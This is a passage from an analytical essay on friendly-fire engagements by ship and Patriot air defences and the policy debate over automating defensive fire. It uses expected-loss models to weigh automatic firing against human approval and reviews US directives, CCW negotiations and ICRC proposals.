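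The batteries wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, which is a very low error rate. But they fired at only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. An operator who ignored how rare missiles were compared with friendly aircraft would have trusted the system's warnings too much.

British investigators blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. They also found that the American crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped it recognise the aircraft (The Register, 2004). An operator in that position had little independent evidence for overruling the computer.

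There was a rational case for automatic mode. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for the Iraqi missiles. They suggest that failing to fire could kill thousands of people, because a missile might carry chemical weapons, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With M = 1,000, W = 10 and k = 0.8, the static firing threshold is only about 0.012. But there were only nine missiles among 41,000 flights, so to reach that threshold, the evidence would have to be about 57 times as likely from a missile as from an aircraft.

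An anti-radiation missile threatens mainly the battery itself. If a contact is either a missile that would kill ten people or a Tornado with a crew of two, the threshold for firing is 0.2, about 16 times the threshold for a chemical attack. A crew that applied the chemical-attack threshold to every missile warning would fire far too readily at this kind of contact.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing after the war recommended operating the batteries manually and setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Any change to protect aircraft therefore had to preserve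 that performance.

### USS Gettysburg: an error that took weeks to build

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, it fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier and had been misidentified as anti-ship missiles. The crew of one jet survived by ejecting before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

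Yemen's Houthi forces had attacked the ships with missiles and drones that night, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. In response, the Navy reassigned jets returning from a strike to defend the ships. Drawing on the 152-page investigation, the article *Five minutes of chaos* reports that some messages went unanswered as the jets came back, and that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly".

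That belief is enough to explain much of the error. If a crew thinks that no friendly aircraft are in the air, it assigns almost no prior probability to an aircraft being friendly, and ordinary evidence can hardly raise it. The lack of an IFF reply then seems to confirm that the aircraft is not friendly.

Several other sources of evidence were weak. Link 16, the network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The War Zone also reported that the ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, restoring it only shortly before the shots, while the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. An operator might reasonably have treated each gap as minor, expecting the other systems to cover it.

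The ships also had little practice together. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's strike. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cited a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates did not challenge mistakes firmly enough.

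The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, Task & Purpose reported. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that no mechanical failure contributed, but the investigation itself listed the poor condition of the IFF and Link 16 systems among the circumstances that made the decision imprudent. The Navy later found the same IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

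The verdict was much harsher than the one on Rogers, partly because the investigators applied a different standard. Crowe asked whether firing was reasonable given what Rogers believed at the time. The Gettysburg inquiry judged the decision by all the information available to the captain, and held that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew. The failures on both ships were in estimating p. Crowe's standard takes that estimate as given and tests only whether the captain chose well, while the later standard also tests how he arrived at the estimate.

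### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets on 2 March 2026, local time, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The US Congressional Research Service also attributes the losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). The cause is less certain. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cited a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles, but this is not an official finding.

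About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Radar never detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The attack may have made air defenders in Kuwait more ready to fire, as the attack on the Stark did in the Gulf, but no published finding links the two. The models don't cover undetected attacks like this one, because they begin with a contact that the defender has detected.

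On 4 December an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The investigation continues, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Neither incident can yet show how a decision to fire went wrong, so the comparison below leaves them out.

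### Was lack of time the main cause?

| | Stark | Vincennes | Patriot | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Too low: officers assumed a harmless flight | Too high: every track from Iran was an assumed enemy | Too high: the protocol suited a heavy missile attack | Too high: observers thought friendly jets had landed |
| Evidence | Crew missed the turn and did not act on the radar lock | Crew misreported altitude and relied on a stray IFF reply | Software misclassified aircraft; IFF worked poorly | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable |
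| Time | 12 minutes from radar contact to launch, then 2 to impact | 7 minutes in view, under 1 for the final decision | Iraqi missiles flew for 3 to 7 minutes | About a minute between the two shots |
| Losses | 37 dead | 290 dead | 3 dead, 2 aircraft | 1 aircraft, no deaths |
| Control | People, with weapons unready | Captain ordered the shot | Largely automatic, with operators present | Captain ordered the shot |

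Lack of time is a more plausible cause for the Vincennes than for the other failures. Rogers was commanding a gun battle while the aircraft approached, and both Crowe and Crist stressed how little time he had. Another minute might have let someone read the altitude aloud from a console, but that check takes only seconds, and the correct figure had been available throughout the flight. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14.

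The officers on the Stark had five minutes between the radar lock and the first launch, and they used almost none of it. On the Gettysburg, the faults that left the jets without a friendly label had existed for weeks. An extra minute would hardly have helped an isolated Patriot operator with a failed IFF system and no other way to identify an aircraft.

Misidentification can also create the shortage of time. An airliner or a returning jet poses no threat, so the ship's crew has no deadline to fire. Once the crew decides that the contact is a fighter or a missile, it believes it must act quickly, which leaves less time to discover the mistake. When a report describes an officer with seconds to decide, the time pressure may therefore be a result of the original error.

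War on the Rocks argues that faster missiles will overwhelm human teams, since some can travel 20 miles in 45 seconds, a distance that took the Exocets almost two minutes. That is a good reason to worry about another attack like the one on the Stark, but it does less to explain the wrong engagements. The article suggests that an algorithm could have recognised Flight 655 from airline schedules, but the flight left 27 minutes late, so a program that only matched departure times might have missed it too. Its route and steady climb would have been more reliable evidence.

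Lack of time helps explain why nobody corrected these errors, but it is a weaker explanation of how they arose. The failures were also not confined to one control mode. People ordered the shots from the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and people failed to defend the Stark, while the Patriot errors happened under a largely automatic protocol.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

These four cases cannot show how often crews get such decisions wrong, because they were recorded as a result of going wrong. On 2 July 1988, the day before the Vincennes fired, the cruiser USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. The Vincennes inquiry mentions this in one sentence. USS Sides also had Flight 655 on its radar and a missile ready on its launcher, but did not fire. A full account of either decision might reveal more about good judgement than another study of the Vincennes.

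The same bias distorts any search for causes. If crews were short of time in three-quarters of recorded failures, that would suggest time pressure was a cause only if crews were short of time less often when they decided correctly. The Gettysburg's IFF and Link 16 had failed repeatedly in the weeks before the ship shot down a jet, and those earlier failures had not led to a shootdown. An investigator can list every fault that preceded the shootdown, but also needs records of uneventful nights to judge how dangerous each fault was.

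Outcomes are also an imperfect guide to the quality of a decision. In the running example, a crew that followed the best rule still engaged 2 of 1,900 harmless contacts. An inquiry into one of these engagements would find that the crew had been wrong about the contact, and might tighten a rule that was already as good as the evidence allowed. A crew that fires recklessly may even be rewarded if the contact turns out to be a real attacker.

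All four cases are American, partly because the United States publishes more of its inquiries than most countries do. But the full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy redacted many of the Gettysburg inquiry's conclusions. The armed forces also wrote or commissioned most of the findings, and they had reasons to protect commanders in some cases and to blame them in others. To estimate error rates, researchers would need logs of every contact that a crew seriously considered engaging, including those that turned away and left nothing to investigate.

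## Which defensive engagements should be automated, and under what rules?

Navies built automatic modes to shoot down missiles that arrive before a person can assess them. Ships with such a mode also meet slower aircraft, most of them harmless, and the case for firing at those without human approval is much weaker.

### A missile and an aircraft

A sea-skimming missile flies very fast, a few metres above the water and straight at the ship, and hardly anything harmless does the same. Suppose a rule for automatic fire uses height, speed and heading, and matches 95% of attacking missiles but only one harmless contact in 1,000. If 5% of contacts are attacking, the odds that a contact matching the rule is attacking are 50 to 1, so p is 0.98. The matching rates are invented, and M, W and k have the same values as in the running example.

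An aircraft in shared airspace is harder to classify. A fighter may approach at the speed and height of an airliner, and an airliner may fly towards the ship because its route passes overhead. If a rule matches 95% of attacking aircraft but also 10% of harmless ones, p is 0.33. Automatic fire would then have an expected loss of 207, compared with 33 for never firing.

Suppose more evidence raises p for the aircraft to 0.81. The next table compares the expected loss from firing automatically with the expected loss from first asking an officer who judges independently and is right 90% of the time. It covers two cases, one where the delay leaves the kill probability unchanged and one where the delay halves it.

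| Contact | Fire automatically | Ask first, k stays at 0.8 | Ask first, k falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, p = 0.98 | 25.6 | 28.0 | 63.3 |
| Aircraft, p = 0.81 | 73.2 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

A fast missile usually belongs in the last column, where asking an officer more than doubles the loss. The delay would raise the loss to 58.8 even if the officer never made a mistake. An aircraft that is minutes away belongs in the middle column, where asking cuts the loss by more than half.

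Asking about the missile slightly raises the loss even when there is plenty of time, because refusing to fire at real missiles adds 7.8 to the loss and sparing harmless contacts removes only 5.4. Asking about the aircraft is worthwhile even when the delay halves the kill probability. In this example, the strength of the evidence matters more than the shortage of time, which supporters of automation usually cite.

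The missile rule also depends on how common attacks are. If one contact in 10,000 is attacking, p for a contact that matches the rule is only 0.09, so most matches are harmless, such as friendly jets flying low and fast. With these figures, the rule is better than never firing only when more than about one contact in 250 is attacking. A ship on a quiet patrol therefore has good reason to keep its weapons ready, which the Stark failed to do, but no good reason to leave them on automatic.

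### Why "defensive" is too broad

The crews that shot down Flight 655, the Tornado and the Gettysburg's own jet all believed they were defending themselves. Calling a shot "defensive" describes its purpose but doesn't indicate how likely the target is to be harmless.

The law of armed conflict also applies to defensive fire. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Every shot from an automatic gun therefore has to meet the rules on attacks, including the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

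A better criterion is how easily something harmless could trigger the weapon. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that reacts to the sound and shape of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers, which fleeing civilians may also be driving. Similarly, something harmless is less likely to be mistaken for the missile than for the aircraft.

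### Choosing a threshold in advance

A commander who sets the criteria for automatic fire chooses a threshold for contacts that have not yet appeared. Weapons control status, the standing order of "free", "tight" or "hold", also sets a threshold in advance for crews and for automatic systems that follow it.

Suppose a ship's identification process labels 60 of 100 attackers "hostile", 38 "unknown" and 2 "friendly". Of 1,900 harmless contacts, it labels 5 "hostile", 295 "unknown" and 1,600 "friendly". For the table, suppose also that nobody orders fire under weapons hold.

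| Status | Attackers engaged | Harmless contacts engaged | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free: all except "friendly" | 98 | 300 | 92,160 |
| Tight: only "hostile" | 60 | 5 | 6,700 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Weapons free would be better than weapons tight only if W were below about 10, a tenth of the loss from a missed attack. Few commanders would accept that figure if asked, yet ordering weapons free in this traffic implies it. The risk of the same order depends heavily on traffic. If a war had emptied the area of all but 20 harmless contacts and the error rates were the same, weapons free would be the best choice even with W at 300.

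How long the order lasts also matters. Suppose 20 harmless contacts an hour cross the area, one in 1,000 matches the missile rule, and the commander estimates a 10% chance of an attack that only automatic fire could stop. Turning on automatic mode for the hour in which the attack is expected prevents an expected loss of 7.6 and causes an expected loss of 6. Leaving it on for 24 hours causes an expected loss of 144 and, if the attack can come only in that one hour, still prevents only 7.6.

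A smaller sector reduces the number of harmless contacts in the same way. A limit on the number of engagements instead protects against a fault that causes repeated mistakes. If a bad radar track triggers two shots and the system must then stop, someone has a chance to find the fault before a third.

### When does a setting count as human judgement?

The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because that is the last moment when anyone can assess its legality. On this view, the commander must consider every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. A captain who switches on automatic mode at eight in the morning must therefore assess then whether a shot at noon would be legal. The ICRC acknowledges that others define the start of an attack differently.

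This standard is demanding, but an officer can meet it for a narrow rule. The officer would need to know which harmless objects could match the criteria, roughly how many will pass through the sector, and what event should end automatic fire. A rule that lets a gun engage unknown contacts above 500 knots may be reasonable in empty ocean during a missile attack, but not once the ship's own jets start to return. An officer who never considered their return has not judged the shots fired after it begins.

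Advance control can also become a formality. An officer who inherits the settings from the previous watch and never examines them exercises almost no control, even though a person chose every setting. The naval mine is an extreme example of control that ends too early. The ICRC classes mines as simple autonomous weapons because a person chooses where to lay them and the target sets them off. The person who laid a mine may be hundreds of miles away when the shipping traffic around it changes.

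The settings also have to stay as the officer left them. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on draft treaty language, wanted to keep a requirement that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters". The ICRC is similarly concerned about machine-learning systems that can alter their own behaviour after activation. An officer cannot judge in advance the effects of criteria that the software may later rewrite.

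### American policy on local defence

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and a person does not have to approve every shot.

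Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that engage objects rather than people "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed platforms and installations. The exemption covers only the senior review, so designers still have to test the system and obtain a legal review, and operators still have to supervise it.

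The exemption fits Phalanx firing at a sea-skimming missile well. The case for automation is also stronger in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together, because one person cannot check them all and because several fast, low tracks are better evidence of an attack than one. The second reason holds only if the tracks are real and independent, since a radar fault can also produce many tracks at once.

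But the exemption does not mention harmless look-alikes. It could seem to apply when a crew mistakes an airliner for a fighter, because an aircraft is an object and the crew will believe it faces a time-critical attack. The directive's general rules on testing and unintended engagements may prevent some such errors, but the exemption would be safer if it also required targets to meet criteria that harmless traffic rarely meets.

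The Pentagon may be revising its policy. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update its policy, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story published by Formosa Deportiva, identified the policy as the one on autonomy in weapons and gave a 90-day deadline. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive.

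The Pentagon had already changed its general targeting doctrine in April. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the new text and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The argument from speed is sound for a missile seconds from a ship, but most targets in a bombing campaign are not about to hit anyone, and many resemble civilian objects.

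A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This cannot be true of Phalanx in automatic mode if "in the loop" is meant in the strict sense. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in American policy.

### The Geneva talks

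Countries negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

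The December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states would provide partly by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A ship's commander chooses these settings before turning on automatic mode. The draft therefore treated limits set in advance as a form of control, provided they were tight enough for the people responsible to anticipate the effects.

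The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it, said the report contained a requirement for control and human judgement and described how to exercise them. His remarks appear in a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and deletions.

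One change turned "human judgement and control" into "control and human judgment", which could suggest that something other than a human might exercise the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the original but accepted the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both nouns.

Ship defences appear to fall within the report's description of LAWS. Before the group adopted the description, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a system falls within the description if people specify a class of targets and the system picks which objects to engage, as Phalanx does. A particular formation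 that the attackers themselves have identified is treated differently.

Fitting the description does not make a weapon illegal. Turkey stated for the record that the text allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection", and does not require constant direct control. That is a fair description of how automatic ship defence works, but it does not specify how narrow the limits must be. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, which would let a state count almost any setting as sufficient control.

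When the review conference ended early on 21 November 2026, states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but had not decided whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that an earlier version said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", and that Russia reportedly objected to both. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome a setback. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

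Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. No treaty specifically regulates automated ship defence. For now, the existing law of armed conflict and each navy's own rules govern it.

### What the Red Cross would allow

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it proposes prohibiting those that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of targets and the area, duration and scale of use. The ICRC's longer paper adds that civilians should be absent and that a person should be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

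The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as missiles, tanks and warships whose military role does not depend on how they are being used at the time. Negotiators removed this restriction from the draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked them to restore it with the wording "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature."

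A sea-skimming missile passes this test, as does an enemy fighter, which the ICRC lists among its examples. The crew of the Vincennes believed it was firing at an F-14, a military objective by nature. Because the restriction applies to the intended target, a system that misidentifies an airliner can still formally comply. The requirement that civilians be absent does more to protect the airliner because it would rule out automatic fire in shared airspace.

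Taken literally, that requirement might also disable a ship's defences in a busy strait just as a missile crossed the horizon. A more workable test is whether civilian traffic could plausibly meet the firing criteria. An airliner at 30,000 feet may be in the same area as a sea-skimming missile, but a rule that allows firing only at targets below 50 metres would exclude it. To exclude a low-flying rescue helicopter, the rule would also need a speed condition.

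According to the ICRC, most current practice is already close to these limits. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. A treaty with these limits would therefore do little to restrict existing ship defences and would mainly affect newer weapons with wider uses.

### High control by default

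In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini instead propose requiring a high level of human control over every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. The person's role is to catch errors, be answerable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. Defences that fire only at incoming projectiles are an obvious candidate for an exception.

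This default suits the aircraft, where the officer has time and may know something that the computer does not. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to automate, which is sensible when navies hold most of the data on errors. The exception is essential for the missile, because requiring approval there would not supply evidence worth the delay, as a check must. An exception for all "defensive" weapons would be too wide, for the reasons above. The exception should specify the kind of target, the harmless traffic and the time available.

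International agreement on exceptions would stop each government from inventing its own. The November conference suggests that such an agreement would be slow to reach and vulnerable to a veto. A navy could adopt the same default in its own rules without waiting for an agreement.

### Would a minimum decision time help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a simpler rule in April 2026. Congress would require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, supervision becomes "rubber-stamping", and that a legal minimum would make full autonomy an exception that someone has to justify.

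But a five-second wait is hardly better than the four-second veto considered earlier. With the same response times, only about three in 1,000 stop commands would arrive in time. Against a missile travelling at 900 m/s, the wait would use almost a quarter of the firing window and provide very little evidence.

The exemption avoids that problem, but the rule would then have little effect in air defence. It would not apply to the fast missile, and an officer watching an aircraft that is several minutes away needs much longer than five seconds. Allowing the 45 seconds calculated earlier would hardly affect the shot. A minimum that grew with the time available would therefore be more useful than a fixed one, especially if the officer also had to consult a source that the system had not used, such as a list of civilian flights.

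The waiver is less of a loophole if the commander has to record it, because a written waiver shows who decided that automatic fire was necessary, for how long and on what grounds. Without a time limit, however, it could easily become permanent.

The group's strongest claim, that human supervision "collapses" under realistic conditions, is broader than the experiments on automation bias support, though none of the participants faced a real missile attack. Critics are right that a last-second veto gives humans no meaningful control at machine speed. Their argument is weaker when a commander chose narrow engagement criteria an hour earlier and can still change them.

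The group also worries that newer machine-learning systems may fail without warning in surroundings unlike their training data. Aegis and Patriot, by contrast, largely follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident. The group gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly in Russia or Germany. In the missile example, the automatic rule matches one harmless contact in 1,000. If that rate rose above one in 75, the rule would no longer be better than never firing. Moving the system to a new theatre could cause such an increase without changing anything on the operator's screen.

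The group therefore wants developers to document known failures, test results and suitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. For ship defence, this documentation may be more useful than the five-second rule, because a commander cannot choose sensible criteria without knowing how often harmless traffic meets them.

### Objections that expected loss leaves out

The models add up losses over many contacts, but the law applies to each attack. Under the 1977 protocol, an object normally used for civilian purposes must be presumed civilian in case of doubt. With W at 30, the static firing threshold is 0.27, so a crew could minimise expected loss by firing at a contact with a 73% chance of being harmless. The law sets no numerical threshold, but it is hard to see how that shot could be lawful if the contact might well be an airliner. A legal minimum for p would therefore have to override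 the calculation whenever a low W would permit such a shot.

Expected loss also doesn't account for who bears the risk. In the aircraft example with plenty of time, asking the officer raises the expected loss from missed attacks from 16.2 to 22.7 and lowers the expected loss from wrong engagements from 57 to 5.7. This moves some danger from passengers to the crew. Many people would consider that right even if the two changes were equal in size, because sailors have accepted risks that passengers have not and the crew would be doing the killing. A navy can include this view by raising W.

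Another objection is that a machine should not decide whether a person dies, however accurate it is. This has little force against shooting down a missile with nobody aboard, but it applies to any crewed aircraft, including a correctly identified enemy fighter. The ICRC partly addresses the objection by insisting that a person must always make the decision to launch an attack, but that person may have decided hours earlier and about a class of objects. An officer looking at a particular aircraft can still refuse for a reason that nobody wrote into the criteria.

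Human involvement does not guarantee that kind of attention. Rogers himself ordered the shot that killed the passengers of Flight 655, because he and his crew mistook the airliner for a hostile aircraft. An officer who has four seconds to veto a shot cannot consider who might be aboard, so the veto gives the people killed no more respect than automatic fire would. Those who defend human decisions on grounds of dignity have to show that the officer will have enough time.

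If switching on automatic mode counts as the start of an attack, the officer who did so should answer for errors that were foreseeable at that point. That is fair if the officer knew the rule's error rate and the traffic in the area. But blaming the officer would be unjust if the error came from a hidden fault or from software that nobody could explain, and the designers may be too far removed for a court to hold them liable. Fixed, readable rules for the final decision to fire would make it easier to establish who made the mistake, even if machine learning helped to track the contact.

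A calculation for one ship can also miss the danger of several automatic systems reacting to each other. If one side's defence fires at the other's patrol aircraft by mistake, the other side's ships may treat the missile as the start of an attack and fire back before either government knows what happened. W should include that risk, but the size of the risk depends on how the opponent has set its weapons, which the captain is unlikely to know.

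Finally, limits that work for one type of target may loosen as navies apply them to others. The ICRC sees a trend towards wider uses and more kinds of targets. A rule for sea-skimming missiles might next cover slow drones, which fly at similar speeds and heights to light aircraft and helicopters, and still be called "defensive". The evidence that justified automatic fire at missiles would not apply to drones, so each extension would need a new count of the harmless traffic that could trigger automatic fire.
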